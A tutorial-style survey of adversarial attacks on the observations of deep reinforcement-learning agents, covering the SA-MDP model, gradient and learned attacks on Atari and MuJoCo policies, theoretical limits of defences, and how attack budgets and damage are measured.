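# Training and testing reinforcement-learning policies against adversarial observations

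## What an attack on an agent's observations is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose a sequence of actions that collects as much reward as possible. An observation attack is a small, deliberately chosen change to what the agent observes that leaves the world itself unchanged. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. If the coordinates place the car slightly to one side of its real position, a route that would be safe from the reported position can run the car into a wall.

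The error in the coordinates can come from an enemy or from sensor noise. A designer who wants safety in the worst case can imagine that someone picks the noise to do as much harm as possible. The word "attacker" therefore covers anyone or anything that alters the observations, including a faulty receiver.

### States, rewards and policies

At each time step the environment is in some true state s. The agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and a, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy, written π, assigns a probability to each action given what the agent observes. Normally the observation matches the true state, or at least the part of it that the sensors can detect. An attack changes the observation so that it no longer matches.

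The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task, such as one game of Pong. Most training algorithms work with a discounted version,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When researchers report how well an agent did, they usually give the plain undiscounted total. The total without an attack is the clean return (many papers say "natural"), and the total while an attack is running is the return under attack.

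Two other quantities come up often. The value function V(s) is the discounted return the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the discounted return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Q matters to an attacker as much as to a designer, because the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions in a state is the most expected return the agent can lose by choosing the wrong action there.

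The policy is now nearly always a neural network, and two training algorithms appear in most experiments on observation attacks. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learns to estimate Q from a stored pool of past steps and then takes the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, adjusts the policy directly, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely and limiting how much each update can change the policy.

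### Adversarial examples and two ways to make them

The attacks come from image classification. An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from one that a network classifies correctly, but that the network gets wrong, often with high confidence. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple account of how this can happen. Suppose a model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε shifts the output most by moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

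A typical Atari agent receives four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, an attack with ε = 0.001 would shift the output of a linear model by about 28m, where m is the average size of the model's weights. That is as much as turning 28 pixels of average weight from black to white. Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less, because its effects mostly cancel.

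A deep network is not linear, but one can treat it as linear close to a given input. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, for a network with parameters θ, input x and correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for every pixel, the direction in which the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes one full step in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

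Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, to change the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

Near-linearity may not be why FGSM works. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, and that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie on different linear pieces of the network. This contradicts the assumption behind the near-linearity explanation, but FGSM still fools networks, whatever the reason.

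Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵏ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π brings the result back into the set of allowed inputs. If the rule is "no pixel may change by more than ε", Π clips every pixel to that range. The method is called descent, even though it increases the loss, because it descends the negative of the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for PGD as the standard test. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attacker who uses only gradients will do much better, but granted that there might be isolated, worse inputs that gradient-based attacks would not find.

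### What changes when decisions come in sequence

These methods move an input away from its correct label, but a policy has no correct label. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used the policy's own top action as the label, assuming that a well-trained policy usually picks well, and changed the input to make that action less likely. A DQN takes the action with the largest estimated value, and a tiny change of input almost never alters which action that is, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the estimates into smooth probabilities to compute the attack, and did not change how the DQN chose its actions during play.

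The more important difference is that an agent's mistake affects the situations it faces next. When a classifier mislabels one photograph, the error has no effect on the next one. An agent that takes a wrong action ends up in a different true state, chooses its next action from there, and may spend the rest of the episode in situations it would otherwise never have encountered. A single altered observation can cause this, even if every later observation is accurate.

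*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows how badly the effects of an attack can accumulate in a simple grid world. The agent earns 1 for reaching a target and loses 1 each time it enters a trap. Its policy is an exact table, with no neural network, and without an attack it walks straight to the target. The attacker can only tell the agent that it is in a cell next to its true one. This is enough to send the agent into a trap repeatedly, because the best action in one cell can be a very bad one in the next.

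The example separates two weaknesses that a defence has to deal with. A network's output may change sharply when its input changes imperceptibly, as happens with classifiers. The policy itself may also be fragile because it relies on exact information about the agent's position, and smoothing the network does not directly fix this.

Because the agent acts over many steps, the attacker can also choose when to attack. Changing an action often does no harm to the agent. In Pong, a small paddle movement is harmless when the ball is far away, and several of the game's six actions have identical effects. The number of changed actions is therefore a poor measure of an attack's success, so attacks for sequential tasks are designed to reduce the agent's return instead.

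### The first attacks, in 2017

Three groups published attacks on deep reinforcement-learning agents within five months. Behzadan and Munir published the first, *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, in January 2017. They attacked a DQN while it was learning to play a home-made version of Pong. The attacker could change pixels but not the score, and did not know the target's parameters. It first trained a DQN to lose at Pong. It also trained a replica of the target on the target's observations, and at each step it altered the frames so that the replica would pick the action chosen by the losing DQN. The target learned from these frames and kept losing throughout the experiment. The attack depends on perturbations transferring from one network to another, as more than 70% did in a separate test.

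In February Huang and colleagues attacked agents that had finished training, the setting most later work adopted. They applied FGSM to every frame of four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders), against policies trained with DQN and two other algorithms. In many cases ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more, and DQN policies were affected most. When the attacker could not see the target network and computed the perturbation on a different one, the damage was smaller but still large in most games. In Pong, a variant that concentrated the change in a few pixels added a fake ball below the real one, and the paddle missed the real ball.

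The headline figure, a change of 0.001, is smaller than the rounding step of an 8-bit image, so saving the frame in that format erases it. Huang and colleagues mention this to show that no human could notice the attack. It also means the attacker must change the numbers after the software has converted the image, because an ordinary 8-bit video feed could not carry this perturbation.

Kos and Song (2017) followed in May with *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, which tested attacks only on Pong. Uniform random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected their agent, while FGSM defeated it at far lower levels. They also tried perturbing only some frames, and found the first sign that an attacker can benefit from choosing when to perturb. Perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 frames an episode, achieved little. Perturbing only when the agent's own value function was high,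 meaning that the agent was close to scoring, took about 120 frames and worked much better.

Kos and Song also retrained their agent on perturbed frames and found that it then withstood FGSM. That result looks weaker after a 2020 test by Zhang and colleagues, who attacked Pong agents with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 1/255, a single grey level. An ordinary DQN's score fell from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest. A DQN trained with half of its frames under attack scored only about 10 without an attacker, and it also fell to −21 under attack.

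### Attacks that leave the observations alone

An attacker can also tamper with parts of an agent other than its observations. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) sorts the attacks it surveys into those on observations and those on the environment's dynamics, and other papers describe more kinds.

- In an attack on actions, the agent observes correctly and chooses well, and the attacker alters the action on its way to the environment.
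- In an attack on rewards, the attacker falsifies the reward signal during training so that the agent learns a policy of the attacker's choosing.
- In an attack on training data, the attacker corrupts the experience from which the agent learns, and the damage outlasts the attacker's presence; Behzadan and Munir's attack is of this kind, though it works by way of observations.
- In an attack on dynamics, the attacker changes how the world responds, for instance a robot's mass or the friction of the floor, and the agent observes the changed world accurately.

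A hostile opponent in a game is a borderline case. Its moves can cause observations that the victim handles badly, but they do so by changing the true state. The term "robust reinforcement learning" can be confusing here because many papers use it only for robustness to changed dynamics. There is no particular reason to expect a policy trained for that to withstand false observations.

### The usual test beds

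Nearly all the evidence comes from two families of simulated tasks. In Atari games, the agent observes a stack of screen images and picks from a short list of discrete actions. The policy therefore resembles an image classifier, and attacks designed for classifiers work on it almost unchanged.

In the other family, the agent tries to move a jointed body forward in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, and Ant has four. The observation is a list of positions, speeds and sometimes forces, and the action is a list of continuous numbers. According to the *Ant* reference page of Gymnasium, the software library that distributes the task, an Ant agent sets eight joint torques at every step. At each step it earns 1 point if its torso is within a permitted range of heights, plus its forward speed, minus penalties for large torques and contact forces. An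 episode lasts 1,000 steps by default, so an ant that stands still scores roughly 1,000 points.

The table gives the sizes and budgets that Zhang and colleagues used in 2021, and the average return of ordinary PPO agents over 50 episodes. Normalisation puts quantities with different units on a comparable scale, and the budget ε limits the change to each normalised number in the observation.

| Task | Numbers in the observation | Budget ε | Clean return | Return under random noise within ε |
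|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3167 | 2101 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4472 | 3007 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7117 | 5486 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5687 | 5261 |

Ant's observation has 111 numbers in older versions of the task, and 84 of them are contact forces, according to Gymnasium's documentation. Version 4 omits those forces by default, leaving 27 numbers, and version 5 has 105. If an attack is limited separately on each number, the total change an attacker can make differs greatly between versions, so returns under attack are not comparable across them.

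Random noise reduced the Hopper and Walker2d agents' returns by about a third and the Ant agent's by less than a tenth. An attacker that had learned over many episodes how to alter observations within the same limit reduced Ant's return from 5687 to −872. An ant that just stops could not score that low, and the recordings show the robot moving in the wrong direction.

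## Deciding what the attacker may do

How much damage an attack does depends on what the attacker may change, what it knows and how often it may act. An attacker who can replace the observation with anything leaves the agent with no useful information. A claim that a policy is robust therefore means little unless it includes these limits.

Zhang and colleagues introduced the standard formulation of the problem in 2020. They started from the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual model of a task with states, actions, rewards and a discount factor γ. In an MDP, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that move. They added a perturbation set B(s), which contains every observation the attacker may show when the true state is s. The result is the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP).

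1. The environment is in true state s, which the attacker knows.
2. The attacker picks an observation o = ν(s) from B(s).
3. The policy receives o and takes action a with probability π(a | o).
4. The environment moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent earns R(s, a, s′).

The last step uses s and ignores o, so a false observation can do harm only by affecting the policy's action. In the MuJoCo tasks, B(s) contains every observation in which each normalised number is within ε of its true value. In the gridworld, it contains the cells next to the true one.

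Zhang and colleagues assumed that ν is a fixed, deterministic function of the current state alone. This restriction does not weaken the attacker against a policy that also has no memory, because the strongest attack on such a policy has exactly this form.

### The strongest attack on a fixed policy

Suppose that training is over and the policy no longer changes. Let V(s) be the discounted return from state s when the attacker does its worst. Then

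V(s) = min over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | o) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. For each permitted observation, the attacker computes the expected reward at this step plus the discounted value of what comes next, then shows the policy the observation with the lowest total.

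V appears on both sides of the equation, so it is not obvious that a solution exists. If two guesses at V differ by at most D in any state, then the term γV(s′) on the right-hand side differs by at most γD. Averaging over actions and next states cannot widen that gap. Taking the minimum cannot widen it either, because if matching entries in two lists differ by at most γD, so do the lists' minima. Each pass through the equation therefore shrinks the gap by a factor of γ, and repeated passes bring all guesses to a single solution. With γ = 0.9, fifty passes reduce the error to about half a percent of its starting size.

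A single attacker minimises the return from every state at once, and it gains nothing by choosing at random. For tasks with few enough states to list, Zhang and colleagues turned the equation into a short program that computes the exact worst case. Atari games have too many states to list, so for neural-network policies researchers have to search for a strong attacker, and the lowest return they find may still be higher than the true worst case.

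### Why defending is harder than attacking

The Bellman equation works because attacking a fixed policy is itself an ordinary MDP. From the attacker's side, the agent is just another part of the environment. The attacker's "actions" are the observations it can show, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. If it shows o in state s, the next state is s′ with probability

Σₐ π(a | o) p(s′ | s, a)

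Observations outside B(s) carry a penalty so large that the best attacker never uses them. Any method that solves MDPs can therefore find the attack. This includes reinforcement learning, which requires only running the agent and observing the results.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends this construction to attackers who can also alter the true state, the action or the reward. The attacker may intervene at four points in each time step, and the attacker's state includes whatever has happened so far in that step. The attacker's goal can also vary. For example, an attacker who wants the agent to follow a target policy earns a reward of 1 each time the agent takes the action that policy prescribes. If the agent has a limited memory, the attacker's state must include its contents, but the problem remains an MDP.

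When the attacker is fixed and the agent chooses its policy, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has to infer the true state s from an observation o, which the attacker shows with a known probability ν(o | s). The best action therefore usually depends on everything the agent has seen and done so far.

*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which memory helps the agent. The attacker can show state s₁ as s₂ and s₂ as s₁, and the two states reward opposite actions. A third state, s₃, always leads to s₁, and the attacker cannot disguise it. An agent that remembers seeing s₃ one step ago therefore knows that it is now in s₁, whatever it observes, while a memoryless agent cannot use that information. In a second version, Kaplowitz and colleagues added a fourth state to make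 the agent less certain of where s₃ leads. They expect an attacker who faces an agent with memory to use more of its misreports to confuse s₁ with the new state.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested whether memory helps an agent in their gridworld, where the attacker repeatedly sends a table-based agent into a trap. They report that agent's reward as minus infinity because the undiscounted total falls without limit, although with their discount factor of 0.9 and a loss of 1 per trap, the discounted return cannot fall below −10. They then held the attacker fixed and used a solver called SARSOP on the resulting POMDP. It produced a finite-state controller, a policy with a small internal memory that changes with each observation. Eight memory states were enough to bring the reward close to its maximum.

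This is good evidence that the table-based policy failed because it had no memory. It is much weaker evidence that the controller is robust, because the controller faced only the attacker that SARSOP had computed it for. An attacker who knew the controller could solve a new attack problem that included its eight memory states. Solvers like SARSOP can also handle only tasks far smaller than those in deep reinforcement learning, so Zhang and colleagues used recurrent neural networks for their larger experiments.

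### A task with no best policy

Suppose a hypothetical task has two states, L and R, and the agent stays forever in the one where it starts. In L, the action "left" gives a reward of 1 per step and "right" gives 0. In R, the rewards are reversed. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The attacker may show the agent either state as the other, and the agent does not see its own rewards.

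Without an attacker, the best policy is to trust the observation, which gives a return of 10 in both states. Under attack, the same policy returns 0 in both, because the attacker swaps the two observations. If the designer assumes that the attacker will always swap them, the agent can act as if it were in the other state and get 10 again. But the return falls back to 0 if the attacker stops swapping, so a defence that is optimal against one fixed attacker can fail completely against another.

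The agent can also ignore its observation and go left with probability p. The attacker then has no influence, and the policy's value is 10p in L and 10(1 − p) in R. Always going left gives 10 in L and 0 in R, while tossing a fair coin gives 5 in both.

Policies that use the observation do no better. Suppose the agent goes left with probability x when it observes L and with probability y when it observes R. In L the attacker shows whichever observation makes "left" less likely, so the value is 10·min(x, y). In R it shows whichever makes "left" more likely, so the value is 10(1 − max(x, y)). The two values add up to 10(1 − |x − y|), which is never more than 10. Always going left achieves 10 in L and always going right achieves 10 in R, so a policy that was best in both states would need values adding up to 20, which no memoryless policy can achieve.

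Zhang and colleagues proved two general results of this kind, both of which differ from what holds in an ordinary MDP.

- Their Theorem 3: in some SA-MDPs there is a randomised policy that no deterministic policy matches in every state. In the two-state task, the coin toss guarantees 5 in both states, and each of the four deterministic policies is worth 0 in at least one.
- Their Theorem 4: in some SA-MDPs no memoryless policy, randomised or not, is best in every state.

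Their own example has three states and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and the attacker may make any state look like any other to the agent. The states form a circle, and the agent can stay where it is or move to the next state. It earns 1 by moving from S₁ or by staying in S₂ or S₃. Without an attacker, the best policy has a value of 100 in every state. The table gives the value of four policies under the strongest attack.

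| Policy | From S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Stay or move at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |

To beat "always stay", a policy must still earn 100 from S₂ and S₃, so it must stay whenever it observes either state. If it ever moved on when it observed S₁, the attacker would show it S₁ in S₂ and S₃ and reduce its reward there. It must therefore always stay, which earns nothing from S₁, where the random policy earns 50.

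The random policy is the extreme case of a policy that acts the same way on every observation the attacker can show it. Zhang and colleagues also proved that the loss to an attacker is small when the policy's action probabilities vary little within B(s), and this bound motivates one family of defences. But acting the same way everywhere also halves the clean return in the table.

### Memory and the choice of starting state

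Theorem 4 covers memoryless policies, and Zhang and colleagues left open whether an agent with memory could be best in every state. Kaplowitz and colleagues settled the question in 2026 by proving that, in the three-state example, no policy is best from every starting state, even if it can use its full history.

To see why, suppose the attacker in the two-state task always shows L, whatever the true state is. The agent then has the same history in both states and acts the same way in both, so its two returns add up to at most 10, however good its memory is. This argument assumes that the agent can't see its rewards. If it could, it would try "left" once, learn from the reward which state it was in, and lose at most one step's reward. Whether the agent receives a trustworthy reward signal after deployment is therefore an important modelling decision. The usual definition of the SA-MDP assumes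 that the agent acts on observations alone.

The difficulty disappears once the designer specifies how likely each starting state is. For a finite task with a given starting distribution, Kaplowitz and colleagues proved that a best policy exists if the agent may use its history and randomise. They also proved that the best policies are exactly the agent's strategies in the Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. If the two-state task starts in L seven times out of ten, always going left is optimal and earns 7 on average. An agent that starts in R gets nothing, however, so a designer who cares about the worst starting state would prefer the coin toss, which earns 5. Benchmark tasks come with a starting distribution, so average return under the strongest attacker is a meaningful target for them, but a policy with a high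 average may still fail completely from some starting states.

### Attackers who never change the best action

These examples suggest a conflict between performing well without an attacker and performing well with one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, replied that the conflict arises only in exceptional states. Let Q* be the action-value function of the best policy without an attacker. For each state s, they defined B*(s) as the set of observations in B(s) at which Q* gives the same best action as at s. Their "consistency assumption" is that B*(s) equals B(s) for every state s.

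*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds the assumption into the model. Its intrinsic state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP) is an SA-MDP in which the attacker must choose from B*(s). Li, Zhang and colleagues proved that, in this model, the best policy without an attacker is also the best policy under attack, in every state. This policy needs neither memory nor randomness.

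The clean optimum takes an action that is right in the true state whichever observation the attacker may show, so it never makes a mistake. No other policy can do better under attack, because the attacker can always show the true state, and the clean optimum is already the best policy in that case.

In the two-state task, B*(L) contains only L and B*(R) contains only R, so the attacker can only report the true state. The theorem holds there, but it no longer covers the attack it was supposed to address. The harmful reports in the gridworld are also excluded, because they change the agent's best move. The ISA-MDP still allows attacks that exploit the network's errors, but not those that exploit what Zhang and colleagues called the intrinsic weakness of a policy. The theorem's usefulness depends on how rare the excluded cases are.

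Li and colleagues' second theorem on this point is that every state where B(s) and B*(s) differ lies within ε of either a state where two actions tie for best or a state where Q* jumps and the best action switches. They argued that ties and jumps of this kind are nearly absent from complex tasks, and estimated the volume of the states where B(s) and B*(s) differ at roughly εᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions of the state. This volume is practically zero when ε is small and d is large.

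The estimate looks too optimistic. It would be right if the exceptional places were isolated points. But if "left" is best in one region of a continuous state space and "right" in another, the two regions usually meet along a whole surface, and the band within ε of a surface has a volume proportional to ε. In many dimensions, this band can fill much of the space even when ε is tiny. Suppose, for illustration, that an Atari agent's 28,224 inputs are independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and that the best action switches when their sum passes half its maximum. Changing every input by 1/255 moves the sum by up to 111. The standard deviation of the sum is only about 49, so the attacker could push around 98% of observations across the boundary. Real frames are not random and no game has this rule, but the calculation shows that a small ε does not guarantee a small exceptional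 set.

Volume is also a doubtful measure of risk because it counts all states equally. An agent spends its time in a small part of the state space, and an attacker who plans ahead can steer the agent towards the states where a false observation does the most harm.

A better argument for Li and colleagues' position is that a wrong action often loses little return when the best actions are nearly tied. If Q* changes by at most K per unit of distance, then acting on an observation that is off by ε reduces expected return by at most 2Kε at that step, and by at most 2Kε/(1 − γ) in total. For a smooth task and a small perturbation budget, this loss may be negligible even if the attacker changes which action looks best at every step. In the two-state task, which is not smooth, a single wrong action loses only 1 out of a return of 10, but the attacker can cause one at every step and reduce the return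 to zero.

The theory also assumes a finite list of actions. When a robot sets continuous torques, the best torque typically changes slightly with the state, so almost no false observation would give exactly the same best action as the true one. Li and colleagues tested their method on MuJoCo robots as well as on Atari, but their existence theorem does not cover the robots.

Their experimental support comes partly from four Atari games. Over five training runs, an agent trained by their method earned almost the same return with and without a ten-step PGD attack. PGD chooses each perturbation separately and does not plan ahead, whereas the theorem is about the strongest attacker. The result makes it plausible that an agent can both play well without an attack and resist per-step attacks in these games, but it cannot show that the best policy without an attacker is safe from an attacker who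 plans.

The clean optimum is often robust, yet ordinary training, which aims at that optimum, produces agents that collapse under tiny perturbations. Li and colleagues argue that this happens because ordinary training keeps the average error of the learned Q small but lets the largest error grow. They constructed a task in which a learned Q can be arbitrarily close to Q* on average, and lead to good choices in nearly every state, while almost every state has a misleading observation within ε. This is possible because the errors can occupy a tiny part of the state space and still be spread so evenly that one is always nearby. If the largest error is small instead, only about a 2ε share of the states in that task remains open to attack. No improvement in the network can remove this remaining exposure, because it comes from the task itself.

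### What it costs to compute an attack or a defence

Attack and defence also differ in the computing time they need. McMahan and colleagues proved that an optimal attack on a fixed policy can be computed in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the task and the policy. An attacker who does not know the task can learn an optimal attack from a polynomial number of interactions. If the attacker may also falsify rewards, the results require the task to have finitely many possible reward values.

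Finding an optimal defence is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem remains NP-hard when a nearly optimal defence is enough, and also when both sides are restricted to memoryless policies. It is hard even when the attack is fixed and known, because finding a good memoryless policy against that attack amounts to solving a POMDP.

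An optimal defence is harder to compute when the attacker can falsify observations. McMahan and colleagues proved that it can be computed in polynomial time if the agent always sees the true state and the attacker can alter only states, actions or rewards. For a task of fixed length, the defender can work backwards from the last step, computing the attacker's best reply to every action in every state, choosing the action in each state that does best against the reply to it, and repeating the calculation for the step before. This method fails when the attacker controls the observations, because the agent no longer knows which state's calculation applies.

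"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the size of the task written out as a table. A table of all possible Atari screens would be far too large to build, so the theorem does not make an optimal attack on an Atari agent practical. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so particular tasks may still be easy.

Kaplowitz and colleagues have made some progress on the harder problem. They split each step of an SA-MDP into two, one in which only the attacker's choice matters and one in which only the agent's does. This turns the SA-MDP into a game in which one player sees everything and the other sees only part, a type for which a solver already existed. For a given starting distribution, their adapted solver computes a pair of strategies with memory such that neither player can gain more than a chosen small amount by switching to another strategy. They ran it on small games with known answers and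 on the Atari game Freeway, where it looked 12 steps ahead, far short of a full game.

### Limits that change the answer

The difficulty of the problem depends on whether B(s) lets two states that need different actions produce the same observation. In the two-state task, halving the attacker's options makes no difference. Suppose the attacker may show L as R but never R as L. The agent can now trust the observation L, but the attacker will never show it. On observing R, the agent still has to guess, and it can reach the same values as before, 10p in L and 10(1 − p) in R.

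Restricting when the attacker may act can help the agent far more, provided that the agent has memory. Suppose the attacker in the two-state task can alter only every second observation, starting with the first, and the agent knows this schedule. An agent with memory may lose the first step's reward, but it sees the true state at the second step and acts on it from then on, which guarantees 9 in both states. A memoryless agent that does not keep track of time cannot guarantee more than 5 in both. A test that limits the number of attacked steps will therefore favour agents with memory, and its results may not hold against an attacker who can act at every step.

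Where the attacker can act also matters. McMahan and colleagues built a 10 × 10 grid in which an agent has 20 steps to get from one corner to the opposite one. It earns 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters a lava cell. The attacker can act only in two unmonitored regions, at the top right and the bottom left. The route that is best without an attacker scores 3 but passes through one of these regions, where optimal false observations reduce the score to −100 and falsified actions reduce it to −160. The optimal defence avoids both regions by passing between them, so it still scores 3 under the strongest attack.

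## Measuring the strength of an attack and the damage it does

False observations cut the agent's score in the lava grid from 3 to −100. Judging such an attack also requires knowing how much effort it took the attacker. Effort and damage need separate measures because equally damaging attacks may take very different amounts of effort, and damage may vary greatly even among attacks with the same nominal budget.

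### What the attacker spends

When an observation is a list of numbers, the perturbation at step t is pₜ = oₜ − sₜ, where oₜ is what the policy receives and sₜ is the truth. A designer can limit the perturbation's size and timing in several ways, which can be combined.

| Limit | Condition | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per step | ‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε at every step | Use the full budget every time, in a new direction each time |
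| Number of attacked steps | pₜ ≠ 0 at no more than k steps | Wait for the moments that matter |
| Total budget per episode | Σ‖pₜ‖ ≤ C | Choose between a few large changes and many small ones |
| Rate of change | ‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ε̄ | Build up a steady bias |

The double bars stand for a norm, which reduces a list of changes to one size. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes each of the 111 numbers in an Ant observation by 0.15, the attack has size 0.15 in the ℓ∞ norm and 1.58 in the ℓ2 norm, so a budget is hard to interpret without knowing the norm.

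Most benchmark results use a budget per step. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) defines this budget as a constant ε, renewed at every step, and evaluates a policy by its worst-case reward at a given ε. A fixed budget ignores that some steps matter far more than others, which Kos and Song's timed attack on Pong exploited. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from a badly corrupted observation in open country, but the same corruption on the bridge makes crossing almost impossible.

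Under a total budget, the attacker has to ration perturbation over the episode. The best perturbation depends on how much budget remains, so the attacker has to track that as well as the true state. Totals can mislead when episodes vary in length. For example, if an attacker topples a robot at step 50, the total is small partly because the episode ended early.

*Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) keeps the usual limit on the size of the perturbation at each step, ε, and adds a limit, ε̄, on how much it can change from one step to the next. With ε = 0.15 and ε̄ = 0.03, an attacker needs ten steps to move the error in one number of the observation from +0.15 to −0.15. This is a better fit for a sensor whose error drifts than for one whose error jumps. *TCRL* (2026) uses a variant in which ε̄ adjusts to the size of the previous perturbation.

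An extra limit on an attacker cannot make its strongest possible attack more damaging, because the limit only removes options. In experiments, a learned attacker with the limit can still do more damage than one without it at the same ε, because having fewer options may help it find a good attack sooner. When this happens, the search for the attack without the limit stopped too early.

Attackers also differ in what they know and can access. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares what attacks require, including the policy's gradients, its learned estimates of reward and safety cost, permission to query it, a written safety specification, recordings of good behaviour, and a copy of the task to practise in.

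An attack with less information about the controller can do more damage than one with more. Fan and colleagues built an attack from 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour per controller and 12,000 steps of practice in a copy of the task, without querying the controller. They tested it on five simulated tasks at three attack budgets each. In 12 of the 15 cases, it caused a higher safety cost than every other attack with the same access. In 7 of those 12, it also beat attacks that used the controller's own reward and cost estimates.

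Needing practice is a drawback for an attacker, who must either risk discovery by practising on the deployed agent or obtain a good copy of it. A tester has neither problem and can make far more attempts. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, whereas earlier work typically used 30 to 200.

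The last measure of an attack is its risk of detection, which does not follow from the size of the perturbation. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) describes attacks that stay undetectable even with large perturbation budgets. In the two-state task, for example, the agent stays in L or R forever. An attacker who always shows the wrong state produces exactly the observations of an unattacked episode that began in the other state, so no check on the observations alone can reveal the attack. If the attacker alternated between L and R, an agent with memory would detect the attack at the second step, because the true state never changes. For camera images, researchers also measure how realistic the altered picture looks.

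### Why equal ε does not make attacks equal

Every pixel has the same range, from black to white, so ε = 1/255 means one grey level anywhere in the image. For a robot, normalisation usually divides each number in the observation by its standard deviation, so ε = 0.15 allows an error of 0.15 standard deviations. That is about 4 degrees for a joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.5 radians, and 0.6 radians per second for a joint speed with a standard deviation of 4 radians per second. Hopper's budget of 0.075 is 19 times an Atari budget of 1/255, but this ratio doesn't show which attacker is stronger.

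The standard deviations typically come from the observations the agent saw during training. If one policy for a robot learns to shuffle and another learns to run with long strides, the shuffling policy sees a narrower range of joint angles, so the same ε allows a smaller physical error in its observations.

Fan and colleagues avoided this by applying ε to the raw numbers, before any normalisation inside the controller. They had to set ε separately for each environment, from 0.003 in a driving simulator to 0.20 for simulated cars and drones. A raw limit has a clear physical meaning for each number, but the same value applies to both metres and radians.

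Different attacks on the same robot and policy, with the same ε, produce a wide range of outcomes. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) ran six attacks on ordinary PPO agents, with ε = 0.075 for Hopper and 0.15 for Ant. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes. SA-RL is the learned attacker from Zhang and colleagues (2021), and PA-AD is the one from Sun and colleagues.

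| Attack | How it chooses the observation | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shows the true state | 3081 | 5381 |
| Random | Adds uniform noise | 2923 | 5329 |
| Critic | Lowers the estimated value of the agent's action | 2035 | 4696 |
| MAD | Changes the policy's action as much as possible | 1763 | 1768 |
| RS | Lowers a separately trained, more robust value estimate | 756 | 1097 |
| SA-RL | Learns over many episodes which observation to show | 79 | −1398 |
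| PA-AD | Learns which way to push the policy, then computes the observation | 823 | −3107 |

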